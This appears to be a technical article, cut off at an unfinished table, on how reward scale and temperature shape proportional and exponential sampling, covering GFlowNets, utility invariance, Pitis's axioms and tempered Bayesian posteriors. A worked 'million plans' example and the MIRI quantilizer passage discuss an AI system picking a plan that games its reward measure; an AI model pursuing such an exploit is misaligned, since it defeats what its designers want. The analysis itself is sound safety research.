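# Reward scale and temperature in systems that sample in proportion to reward

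## Sampling by reward instead of maximizing it

In machine learning, a reward is a score for an option, such as a move in a game, a molecule, an answer to a mathematics problem or a whole plan of action. Higher scores are better. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training on rewards, aims for the highest expected reward, and a system that fully achieves this picks a top-scoring option every time. A reward sampler instead picks at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked, so it doesn't always choose the best one.

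How strong the tilt is depends on the rule that turns rewards into probabilities. Two rules dominate the literature, and they behave quite differently.

### From rewards to probabilities

Both rules start from a base distribution, μ, which gives each option's probability before accounting for reward. In work on language models, μ is usually the model before reward training. Where nothing favours one option over another, μ is uniform.

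Proportional sampling chooses option x with probability proportional to μ(x)R(x), where μ(x) is the option's base probability and R(x) is its reward. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all options gives the actual probabilities. Rewards must be non-negative because probabilities can't be negative, and an option with zero reward is never chosen.

Exponential sampling replaces μ(x)R(x) with μ(x)exp(βR(x)), where exp(βR(x)) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power βR(x). The multiplier β is called the inverse temperature, and 1/β is the temperature. These terms come from physics, where the same formula describes how a hot system spreads over many states while a cold one settles into the few with the lowest energy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and reinforcement learning researchers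 call it a softmax policy. The rule also works with negative rewards, because the exponential of any real number is positive.

If options A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 3 and the base distribution is uniform, the proportional weights equal the rewards and total 6. The exponential weights at β = 1 are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which total about 30.19.

| Rule | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 3) |
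|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Exponential sampling, β = 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Maximization | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The behavior of the sampler depends heavily on the choice of β = 1. At β = 0 the reward has no effect, and the sampler is just the base distribution. As β grows without limit, the sampler approaches a maximizer over the options the base distribution allows. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) states both limits for language models. With the three options above, C has a 37% chance of being chosen at β = 0.1 and a 99.3% chance at β = 5. "Exponential sampling" therefore covers everything from near-indifference to near-certainty, so we can infer little about how cautious a system is from the name alone.

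The base distribution μ matters too. If A starts with 80% and the others with 10% each, proportional sampling picks C only 23% of the time, and exponential sampling at β = 1 picks it 41% of the time. A maximizer still always picks C, because μ affects its choice only by determining which options are possible.

The usual measure of how far a sampler has moved from its base distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over options drawn from the sampler, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the sampler's probability to the base probability, and its unit is the nat. In the uniform example, the divergence from the base distribution is 0.09 nats for proportional sampling, 0.27 nats for exponential sampling at β = 1, and 1.10 nats (the natural logarithm of 3) for maximization.

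KL divergence also explains where the exponential rule comes from. Suppose a designer wants high expected reward but charges the sampler for every nat of movement, at a price of 1/β per nat. The quantity to maximize is then

expected reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from μ.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the answer briefly. The derivation differentiates the objective with respect to the probability p(x) of each option, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and sets the result to zero. This gives log p(x) = log μ(x) + βR(x) + a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives exponential sampling. (The paper follows a common but confusing convention of using β for the penalty per nat. Here that penalty is the temperature, and β is its inverse.) In the three-option example, with a penalty of 1 per nat, exponential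 sampling scores highest at 2.31, followed by proportional sampling at 2.25, the base distribution at 2.00 and maximization at 1.90.

Developers often fine-tune language models on this objective, so the ideal end point of that training is an exponential sampler, even if nobody calls it one. How much randomness remains depends on the strength of the KL penalty, which sets the temperature. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself. On that account, a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and must be tuned carefully to prevent collapse.

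Sampling in proportion to a positive reward R is the same as exponential sampling on log R at β = 1, because R = exp(log R). Practitioners often sample in proportion to a power of the reward, as *Routing by Reaching* (2026) describes. This power, called the reward exponent, acts as an inverse temperature on log R. For example, squaring the rewards 1, 2 and 3 gives weights of 1, 4 and 9 and probabilities of about 7%, 29% and 64%, close to those in the table's exponential row.

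Bayes' rule has the same form. A hypothesis's posterior probability, which is its probability given the data, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data. If three theories start out equally plausible and assign the observed data probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This is the proportional row of the table again, with the prior as base distribution and the likelihood as reward. But the likelihoods come from a probability model, so there is no temperature to choose.

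### GFlowNets and the case for variety

It is easy to add up the weights of three options and draw one, but there are too many possible molecules or long proofs to list. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proposed the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, for such cases in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object step by step, for instance a molecule fragment by fragment, and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive reward. More recent theory, including *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026), keeps the same definition.

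Sampling in proportion to reward is hard because several construction orders can lead to the same object. Suppose A, B and C are each built through one of two halfway states, U or V. A is reachable only from U, C only from V, and B from either. A method that treats every route as a separate item counts B twice, so the weights change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 3, and B comes up half the time instead of a third. This bias becomes exponentially bad for large molecules, which can be built in an enormous number of orders.

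A GFlowNet avoids the double count by treating probability like water in pipes. The total reward, 6, enters at the start. Inflow must equal outflow at every junction, and the flow into each finished object must equal its reward. One solution sends 2 units through U, split evenly between A and B, and 4 through V, with 1 going to B and 3 to C. A sampler that chooses each step in proportion to the flow reaches U with probability 1/3 and V with probability 2/3. It then ends at B with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, which is B's share of the total reward.

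During training, the network estimates the flow along each step, and the loss penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow. Bengio and colleagues proved that when the flows match everywhere, the network samples finished objects with exactly the intended probabilities. In practice, training doesn't achieve a perfect match, and a small remaining loss is informative only if the training samples cover the places where the flows disagree. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* makes this condition explicit.

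Sampling in proportion to reward can be more useful than maximizing it because the reward is a stand-in for what the chemist cares about. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) points out that drug designers typically score a molecule by an estimate of how tightly it binds to a target protein. The estimate contains both random and systematic errors. Even a perfect estimate would leave out most of what happens in the body. A molecule optimized only for binding might also bind to many other proteins, and so be toxic. A laboratory that can test a large batch at once also does better with many different high scorers than with the top scorer and its near-copies.

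The original experiments support the claim about variety. The reward came from a model that predicts docking scores, which are computed estimates of binding. The researchers rescaled the scores so that most fell between 0 and 10, because proportional sampling needs positive numbers. They compared the top 1,000 molecules from each method by average pairwise similarity, where 1 means that two molecules match on every structural feature compared. The average was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.59 for MARS, an older kind of sampler that improves molecules by repeated small edits. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular skeletons with a reward above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100. These rewards all come from the predictive model, so it is still unknown how many of the molecules would work as drugs.

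Sampling can also favor high rewards too weakly. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that a large number of mediocre objects can take up most of the probability, however good the few best ones are. Suppose a million options have reward 1 and a single option has reward 3, with a uniform base distribution. Proportional sampling picks the best option about three times in a million draws, and exponential sampling at β = 1 picks it about seven times. Increasing β from 5 to 10 raises the probability of picking it from 2% to 99.8%.

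### Two meanings of "proportional to reward"

Authors often don't distinguish sampling in proportion to reward from sampling in proportion to the exponential of reward, although the difference matters a great deal. Sungsoo Ahn's tutorial *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers* (2026), a clear and careful introduction, describes GFlowNets as sampling objects "proportionally to their reward", but in the next sentence the probability is proportional to exp R(x). In Ahn's example, molecule A has reward 4 and molecule B has reward 2, and he correctly calculates that A comes up e⁴/e² ≈ 7.4 times as often. If the probability were proportional to the reward itself, A would come up twice as often.

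"Reward" names two different quantities in this literature. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) defines the reward as the unnormalized probability and calls its negative logarithm the "energy", while Ahn's tutorial defines the reward as the logarithm of the unnormalized probability. Both usages are mathematically consistent, but using a reward function from one setting in the other produces a different sampler. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) uses "reward matching" for sampling in literal proportion to reward, but the name does little to remove the ambiguity because other authors use the term more loosely.

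The gap can be far wider than 2 against 7.4. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted GFlowNet training to language models that solve mathematics and coding problems. They write that their method samples reasoning paths "in proportion to their rewards", but their formula is exponential, with β = 15 and the original language model as base distribution. They first rescale the rewards within each group of sampled answers so that one unit equals one standard deviation. Before a further correction for answer length, if one answer's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times what they were under the original model. Sampling is still somewhat random, but few readers would expect so large a factor from the phrase "in proportion".

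Safety researchers became interested in sampling for much the same reason as the chemists did. A reward leaves things out, and the highest-scoring option may be the one that exploits the omission. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed drawing at random from the better-scoring part of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gave the example of a system that maximizes stock-market winnings and crashes the market in the process. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) likened Bayesian learning to reward matching because both retain several good answers. But the later safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on approximating a posterior and uses no reward.

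Maximizing a reward depends only on which option scores higher, but exponential sampling also depends on the size of the difference. For most rewards, that size depends on a unit someone chose for convenience. Ahn's two molecules could just as well have scored 40 and 20 instead of 4 and 2, and at β = 1 the odds between them would then be about 485 million to one. This leaves open what, if anything, determines the temperature.

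## What a change of unit or zero does to each sampling rule

Rewards usually have no meaningful unit or zero, which makes it much harder to choose a temperature. This affects the two sampling rules in opposite ways.

### Why reward has no natural unit or zero

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, is the usual starting point for putting numbers on how good things are. It begins with an agent's choices between gambles. If those choices are consistent enough, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Many different sets of utilities fit the same choices.

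Suppose an agent prefers C to B and B to A, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and flipping a coin between A and C. Then B's utility must be halfway between those of A and C. The utilities of A, B and C could be 1, 2 and 3, or 0, 0.5 and 1, or −40, 0 and 40. The agent would make the same choices in each case.

Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short general proof. Take a better outcome x and a worse outcome y. For any outcome z in between, there is some probability λ at which the agent is indifferent between z and a gamble that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. Every utility function that fits the agent must place z exactly the fraction λ of the way up from y to x. Outcomes better than x or worse than y follow by the same method. So the numbers for x and y determine all the others, and those two numbers are free as long as x gets the larger one. Any two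 utility functions for the same agent therefore differ only by a positive affine transformation: one equals a times the other plus b, with a positive. The multiplier a changes the unit, and b moves the zero. (Multiplying every number by 2 means measuring in a unit half as large.)

Changing the unit or zero of the reward does not affect an agent that maximizes, because the best option under R is also the best option under aR + b for any a > 0. The theory of maximization therefore leaves the unit unspecified and gives no basis for choosing one when sampling.

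Most rewards in machine learning don't come from anyone's choices between gambles, but their scales are just as arbitrary. The paper that introduced GFlowNets, for example, rescaled its docking scores to suit the method. Even a reward in dollars has an arbitrary scale. An exponent has to be a pure number, so β must be measured "per dollar", and β = 1 is a thousand times stronger when the rewards are in dollars than when they are in thousands of dollars.

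### Each rule ignores one of the two changes

The difference between the rules shows up in the odds between two options x and y. Leaving aside the base probabilities, which multiply both formulas in the same way, the odds are

proportional sampling: R(x) / R(y)

exponential sampling: exp(β(R(x) − R(y))).

A change of unit multiplies every reward by a constant a. This doesn't affect proportional sampling, because a cancels in the ratio R(x) / R(y), but in exponential sampling it has the same effect as multiplying β by a. A change of zero adds a constant b to every reward. This doesn't affect exponential sampling, because b cancels in the difference R(x) − R(y), but it changes the ratio in proportional sampling to (R(x) + b) / (R(y) + b).

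Which behavior is better depends on what the scores measure. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, compare the score pairs (0, 1) and (100, 101). Exponential sampling at β = 1 picks the higher score 73% of the time in both cases. Proportional sampling picks it every time in the first case and 50.2% of the time in the second. Laha and colleagues think the two scores in the second pair should get nearly equal probabilities. That is reasonable if the scores are kilograms of product, where zero means none and 101 is only 1% more than 100. If the scores are utilities, the two pairs could describe the same preferences, and a sampler should then treat them the same way.

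This problem also arises in genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and traditionally copy them into the next generation in proportion to their scores. In *Boltzmann Weighted Selection Improves Performance of Genetic Algorithms*, De la Maza and Tidor (1991) copied candidates in proportion to exp(score/T) instead. They noted that adding a constant to every score then does not affect selection, and that changing the score's units does not either, provided T is converted too, since it has the same units.

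They also measured the traditional method's implicit temperature, the T whose exponential shares came closest to the proportional ones in each generation. It rose during the run, so the algorithm became less selective just when it should have been refining its best candidates. A short calculation suggests why. When rewards cluster around a level u, log R rises by about 1/u for each extra unit of reward, so proportional sampling behaves much like exponential sampling at temperature u. As the population improves, u rises and so does the temperature. De la Maza later proved in *Boltzmann Selection Procedure* that proportional selection loses selective pressure during a run when scores are normally distributed.

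In the 1991 experiments, the exponential version clearly outperformed the proportional one. On the hardest of three pattern-finding problems, it needed 16.9 generations on average, against 34.2 for the proportional version. But de la Maza and Tidor had first tried ten starting temperatures to find one that suited the problem, and they expected the right value to vary with the scale of the scores.

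### A million plans

A larger example shows how much the choice of unit and zero can matter. Suppose a system chooses among a million plans with a uniform base distribution. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary and have reward 1, and 999 are good and have reward 2. The remaining plan is an exploit that gets reward 10 by gaming the measure, and nobody would want it carried out. The table gives the probability that the system picks the exploit when the same rewards are written with different units and zeros.

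| Reward written as | Ordinary, good, exploit | Proportional sampling | Exponential sampling, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1, 2, 10 | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 2R | 2, 4, 20 | 0.001% | 98.5% |
| R/2 | 0.5, 1, 5 | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| R − 1 | 0, 1, 9 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| R + 100 | 101, 102, 110 | 0.0001% | 0.8% |

Every row describes the same plans and the same preferences between gambles. Under exponential sampling, doubling the rewards changes how often the system picks the exploit from about once in 125 draws to almost always. Multiplying them by about 1.54 is enough to make the exploit as likely as all the other plans combined.

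Under proportional sampling, subtracting 1 from every reward makes the exploit about 900 times as likely. With the original rewards, 99.8% of draws are ordinary plans. After the subtraction, ordinary plans have zero reward and never appear, and 99.1% of draws are good plans. The exploit is still rare only because there are 999 good plans. If they had been ordinary too, the subtraction would have left the exploit as the only plan with a positive reward, and the sampler would have picked it every time.

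### Why no such rule can ignore both

The only weighting formula that does not depend on either the unit or the zero of the reward is the trivial one, which samples from the base distribution without using reward.

To see why, consider any rule that gives option x the weight μ(x)g(R(x)), where g is a fixed function of the option's own reward. Proportional sampling has g(r) = r, and exponential sampling has g(r) = exp(βr). Assume only that a higher reward never gets a lower weight. If the rule ignores the zero, the odds between rewards r and s must stay the same when both go up by b:

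g(r + b) / g(s + b) = g(r) / g(s).

No weight can be zero here. If g(s) were zero and g(r) positive, the rule would never pick an option with reward s over one with reward r, and this would have to stay true after any shift. But adding r − s to both rewards changes the first option's reward to r, so g(r) would also have to be zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is positive.

Now set s = 0 and write h(r) for g(r)/g(0). The condition becomes

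h(r + b) = h(r) × h(b),

so adding rewards multiplies weights. It follows that h(2) is the square of h(1), h(1/2) is its square root, and so on for every fraction. Because weights never fall as reward rises, the values at the fractions also determine everything in between. The only solutions are h(r) = exp(βr) with β at least zero. Ignoring the zero therefore forces the exponential form.

If the rule must ignore the unit too, multiplying rewards by a must leave the odds unchanged. The odds go from exp(β(r − s)) to exp(aβ(r − s)), which are equal for every a only if β = 0. All the weights are then equal, and the sampler draws from the base distribution.

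The argument also works in the other order. For positive rewards, if the odds must not depend on the unit, g must be a power of the reward, r^k, where k is the reward exponent. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the odds unless k = 0. The two arguments are parallel because the power rule is the exponential rule applied to the logarithm of the reward, as Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimal Approximation*. Changing the unit multiplies R by a constant, which adds a constant to log R and so only changes its zero.

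Each kind of invariance limits what a rule can promise. If a rule ignores the unit and its expected reward ever falls short of the maximum, the shortfall can be made as large as you like by multiplying the rewards. Such a rule can't guarantee to come within, say, 1 unit of the best. Exponential sampling can: Epasto and colleagues restate a known result that β = log(N)/δ brings the expected reward within δ of the maximum for any N equally weighted options. What it can't guarantee is a fixed percentage of the maximum. With rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 and β = 1, it chooses almost at random and gets about 75% of the maximum on average, and with many options at 0.001 it would get little more than half. (Epasto and colleagues state both limits for all rules, but maximization is an exception to both, so the limits are best read as applying to smooth rules.)

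For a million options and δ = 1, the formula gives β = 13.8. In the example above, this value guarantees an expected reward of at least 9, which the system can reach only by nearly always picking the exploit. A guarantee of near-optimal reward is therefore desirable only if the reward can be trusted.

### Rules that compare options with one another

The proof applies to rules that compute each option's weight from that option's reward alone. Its conclusion may not hold for rules that use the whole set of rewards. Maximization is one exception, because it depends only on which reward is highest. Drawing at random from the top 1% of the base distribution by reward and drawing ten options and keeping the best are also exceptions, because both depend only on how the rewards rank the options. Another is dividing rewards by their standard deviation before exponential sampling, as FlowRL does, because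 a change of unit multiplies the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels. Thompson sampling, which picks whichever option looks best in one random draw from the agent's beliefs, also compares options with one another.

The drawback of all these rules is that the odds between two options can depend on what else is available. For example, ε-greedy choice, a common method in reinforcement learning, picks uniformly at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise picks the best option. If ε = 0.1 and the only options are A and B, with B better, then B is picked 19 times as often as A. If a still better option C is added, C is picked most of the time, and A and B become equally likely even though nothing about either has changed.

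With three or more options, this drawback is unavoidable. A change of unit or zero doesn't affect a rule that always gives the better of two options odds of 7 to 3, and the rule works when there are only two options. But if the odds are 7 to 3 for C over B and 7 to 3 for B over A, they must be 49 to 9 for C over A, while the rule requires 7 to 3. Odds that don't depend on the other options must multiply along a chain like this, so they must come from a separate weight for each option, and the proof above applies.

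Laha and colleagues built a compromise, a family of rules that use the sum of all the scores and have an adjustable setting q. For positive scores, the rule at q = 0 is proportional sampling. As q grows, the rule approaches sparsemax, which doesn't depend on where the scores' zero is and gives weak options a probability of exactly 0. For the scores 100 and 101, the higher one gets 50.2% at q = 0, about 75% at q = 100, and 100% in the limit. A designer can use q to get some control over how much the zero matters. However, q is in the same units as the scores, so someone who doesn't know what the scores mean has no better basis for choosing q than for choosing β.

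### How far a change of scale can push a sampler

For exponential sampling, a change of unit can take the sampler anywhere between the base distribution and a maximizer. How fast it approaches the maximizer is easy to bound. Suppose there are N equally weighted options, and the best one leads the runner-up by a gap Δ. Each of the other N − 1 options has at most exp(−βΔ) times the weight of the best. Together, then, their probability is at most

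(N − 1) exp(−βΔ).

If the base distribution isn't uniform and gives the best option probability m, then (1 − m)/m replaces N − 1.

In the million-plan example, the gap is 8 and the bound at β = 1 is about 335, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Doubling the rewards raises the gap to 16 and lowers the bound to 11%, while the true probability is 1.5%. Tripling the original rewards lowers the bound to 0.004%. The number of options therefore offers only modest protection, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8 and a million alternatives offset only about 14 units of βΔ. A trillion alternatives would offset about 28, and doubling the rewards again would exceed that by raising the gap from 16 to 32.

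Proportional sampling has a narrower range. Adding a large constant to every reward brings all the ratios close to 1, and the sampler approaches the base distribution. In the last row of the table, the exploit is only about 9% more likely than an ordinary plan. In the other direction, the designer can subtract no more than the lowest reward, because weights can't be negative. In the example, this limits the exploit's probability to 0.9%. The limit depends on how the rewards are spread out, so nobody can calculate it without knowing them.

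With infinitely many options, the reward scale can determine whether a distribution exists. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* gives an example in which the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and are weighted equally apart from reward. Option n has a reward of −2 log n. At β = 1 the weights are 1/n², which add up to about 1.64, so dividing by the total gives valid probabilities. At a temperature of 2, or equivalently with every reward halved, the weights are 1/n. Their sum is infinite, so no sampler with these proportions exists.

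Making rewards larger can break exponential sampling by making the total weight infinite, which leaves the probabilities undefined. Suppose option n has base probability 1/2ⁿ and reward n. Exponential sampling works at β = 0.5, but doubling the rewards has the same effect as raising β to 1, and the total is then infinite because eⁿ grows faster than 2ⁿ. Proportional sampling can fail in the same way when the zero changes. With equal base weights, rewards of 1/n² have a finite total, but adding even 0.001 to each reward makes it infinite.

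### What Pitis's theorem settles and what it leaves open

If the choice of zero shouldn't affect the sampling probabilities, as utility theory suggests, the proof above leaves only exponential sampling. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, develops this idea into a full justification for agents that act over many steps. For these agents, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, while for a single choice it is just the reward.

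A justification has to deal with an apparent conflict. In expected utility theory a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, so an agent can never do better by randomizing than by taking its best option. Agents that sample exponentially are usually described as getting a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out their choices are, and the theory has no place for such a bonus. Pitis resolves this by separating chance from choice. The usual axioms apply to chance, meaning randomness in the environment: the agent has expected-utility preferences over fixed plans, and its preference between two plans with the same first action depends on the expected value of what comes next. Different axioms apply where the agent itself chooses from a menu of actions:

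- **Policy independence:** the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- **Value independence:** an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- **Policy monotonicity:** an action with a higher value has a higher probability.
- **Value monotonicity:** improving an action never makes the menu worth less.

Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when, for some positive β, it samples each action in proportion to exp(β × value). The value of the menu is then 1/β times the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials, which equals the expected value of the chosen action plus 1/β times the entropy of the sampling distribution.

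The first half of the proof resembles the earlier one. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and monotonicity makes ψ exponential. This step needs a third action because, with only two, any increasing curve would work as long as the two probabilities add up to one.

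The second half derives the value of the menu. By value independence and monotonicity, removing an action with probability p must lower the menu's value by an amount f(p) that depends only on p. Adding the second and third actions in either order must give the same total. Together with the two-action case, this condition leaves only f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p). For the three options with rewards 1, 2 and 3 at β = 1, the whole menu is worth 3.41, and without C it is worth 2.31. The loss of 1.09 equals −log(1 − 0.665), where 0.665 is C's probability. The menu is worth more than its best option because, under the axioms, having a choice has value.

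That last feature is open to dispute, and Pitis acknowledges that value independence is a strong assumption. But the sampling formula follows from the two policy axioms and doesn't need value independence. Policy independence is also a poor fit when some options are near-duplicates of others. More important for temperature, policy independence already requires the agent to ignore the zero. Pitis justifies this by the utility scale derived from the axioms about chance, but that scale leaves the unit as arbitrary as the zero. An agent that ignored both would have β = 0, which policy monotonicity forbids, so the axioms have to let the unit affect the policy.

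As a result, the theorem shows that some β exists but does not determine its value. Pitis states that multiplying all rewards by a and dividing β by a leaves every choice probability unchanged. In the million-plan example, β = 2 with the original rewards gives the exploit the same 98.5% probability as β = 1 with doubled rewards. Someone observing the agent's choices can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward scale.

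When developers fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty, only the ratio of the reward multiplier to the penalty weight β affects the ideal end point, so tuning the two separately wastes effort. If a developer tries the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for each, the 25 combinations have only nine different ideal end points.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, if β is known, the choices of an exponential sampler determine its reward except for two adjustments. One is potential shaping, which adds bonuses that depend on the situation and cancel out over time. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Rescaling isn't among them, because a known β fixes the unit. An observer who doesn't know β can't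 tell an agent with small rewards and a high β from one with large rewards and a low β.

The unit of reward also affects how large β must be for an exponential sampler to have finite values. Pitis gives an example with two repeatable actions. The safe one has reward 10 and halves the weight of the future, and the risky one has reward −25 and doubles it. An agent that always takes the best action repeats the safe one and gets a total value of 20. An exponential sampler takes the risky action some of the time, and below β ≈ 0.38 it does so often enough that its value equation has no finite solution. Pitis calls this a minimum rationality threshold, but also writes that "any claim about the 'right' temperature is vacuous without fixing the reward scale". With rewards of 100 and −250, the problem is the same but the threshold is 0.038.

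## Why a Bayesian posterior has a temperature of one

A Bayesian posterior has the same form as an exponential sampler whose reward is the log-likelihood. The unit of a reward is arbitrary, but the scale of a log-likelihood is fixed, because doubling it would change what the hypotheses predict. The posterior therefore has a temperature of one.

### Where the exponent comes from

Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and gets heads. The probability of drawing a 70% coin and getting heads is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and for a 30% coin it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Getting heads rules out every case with tails, so the probability that the coin is a 70% coin is now 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7.

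Let π(θ) be the prior probability of hypothesis θ and p(x|θ) the probability it assigns to the data x. The joint probability that θ is true and x occurs is π(θ)p(x|θ), and dividing this by its total over all hypotheses gives the posterior. The likelihood has an exponent of one because it appears once in the joint probability.

A tempered posterior is instead proportional to π(θ)p(x|θ)^w. Like a reward exponent, the power w acts as an inverse temperature, here on the log-likelihood. In the coin example, w = 2 raises the probability of a 70% coin from 70% to 84.5%.

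### The sum over possible data

Under any hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible observations must sum to one. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The squares, 0.49 and 0.09, sum to only 0.58, and the square roots sum to 1.38. Raising a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the power w makes it smaller when w is above one and larger when w is below one. So unless w is one, the sum stays at one only for deterministic hypotheses.

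If the probabilities sum to the same wrong total under every hypothesis, the error cancels when the posterior is normalized. The squared probabilities of heads and tails also sum to 0.58 for a 30% coin. Dividing by 0.58 gives the probabilities for coins that land heads 84.5% and 15.5% of the time. Using w = 2 with the original coins therefore gives the posterior that ordinary Bayesian updating would give for these more biased coins.

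If the bag also contains fair coins, even this reinterpretation fails. The squared probabilities of heads and tails for a fair coin sum to 0.5, and no set of three coins has an ordinary posterior that matches the tempered one both after heads and after tails.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, give the general condition. They consider any update that multiplies the prior by exp(−loss), up to a scale factor in the exponent. It is an ordinary Bayesian posterior exactly when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. (They also offer a shortcut, which is to check that exp(−loss) has the same sum over data for every hypothesis. Passing this check is enough, but failing it is not conclusive, because a data-only term can change the sums without changing the posterior.)

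If measurement errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, tempering the likelihood by raising it to the power w is equivalent to changing the variance from σ² to σ²/w. Setting w = 4 halves the standard deviation, which treats the instrument as twice as precise as it is in the model. At a temperature of one, w = 1 and the variance remains σ².

The sum also stops a hypothesis from fitting everything. McAlinn and Takanashi give the example of estimating the spread σ of measurements around zero. The negative log-likelihood of a measurement y is y²/(2σ²) + log σ, plus a constant. With only y²/(2σ²) as the loss, a larger σ fits better whatever the data. The log σ term penalizes a larger spread, because a hypothesis that allows for many outcomes must give each of them less probability.

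Doubling a reward violates no constraint. The sampler's probabilities must sum to one over the options, but dividing by the total ensures this at any β, and there is no second space over which anything must sum to one. Even if the reward depends on the situation, like a grade for answer x to question s, exp(R(x, s)) need not have the same sum over questions for every answer.

### Which other arguments single out one

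Tempered posteriors don't depend on the order of the evidence, whatever the value of w. Updating on one toss and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once, because the weights p(x₁|θ)^w and p(x₂|θ)^w multiply to the same product in either order. So the popular argument for Bayes' rule that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter doesn't single out w = 1. It only excludes other procedures, such as raising the whole posterior to the power w after each toss, which would give the first toss an exponent of w² and the second an exponent of w.

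Scoring rules do single out w = 1. Suppose that, after the toss, the agent reports a probability for each kind of coin and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true kind. If the toss is heads, the agent believes there is a 70% chance that the coin is the 70% kind. Its expected score is then −0.611 if it reports the ordinary posterior, −0.677 at w = 2 and −0.631 at w = 0.5. Any report other than the ordinary posterior has a lower expected score, and the difference is the KL divergence from the ordinary posterior to that report. This calculation takes the expectation under the agent's own prior and likelihood, so it shows that tempering is a mistake according to the agent's model, but not that the model is right.

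*Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (Zellner, 1988) offers a different justification, which treats updating as a process that should neither lose nor add information. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are the new distribution over hypotheses and p(x), the overall probability of the data. Zellner measured the information in each as the average of its logarithm under the new distribution. Output minus input then equals the KL divergence from the new distribution to the Bayesian posterior, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the two-coin example, this difference is 0.057 nats at w = 2 and 0.021 nats at w = 0.5.

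By this measure, even the vaguer posterior at w = 0.5 has "added" information, which is odd. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) make a similar complaint in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, but with the opposite sign, so every rule other than Bayes' appears to lose information, even one that concentrates more tightly around the truth. They conclude that Bayes' rule is unique here because of the chosen measure. José Bernardo had already objected, in a comment published with Zellner's article, that the axioms of information support log-probabilities, not log-likelihoods.

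Zellner's measure also gives the log-likelihood and the log-prior equal weight. In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), Zellner mentions extensions that allow for inputs of varying quality. If the log-likelihood has weight w instead, the tempered posterior minimizes the gap, but the gap closes completely only if p(x) is replaced by the tempered total. At w = 2 in the two-coin example, this total is 0.29 for heads and 0.29 for tails, which is not a probability distribution because the values sum to 0.58. Zellner's argument therefore singles out a weight of one only if it also uses the same sum over data.

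### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a coin could have any probability θ of landing heads, all values are equally plausible at first, and ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood, which makes it a Beta(8, 4) distribution. Its parameters are the counts of heads and tails, each plus one. Raising the likelihood to the power w = 2 gives θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶, and the posterior becomes Beta(15, 7), the same as for 14 heads in 20 tosses.

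| | Ordinary posterior, Beta(8, 4) | w = 2, Beta(15, 7) |
|---|---|---|
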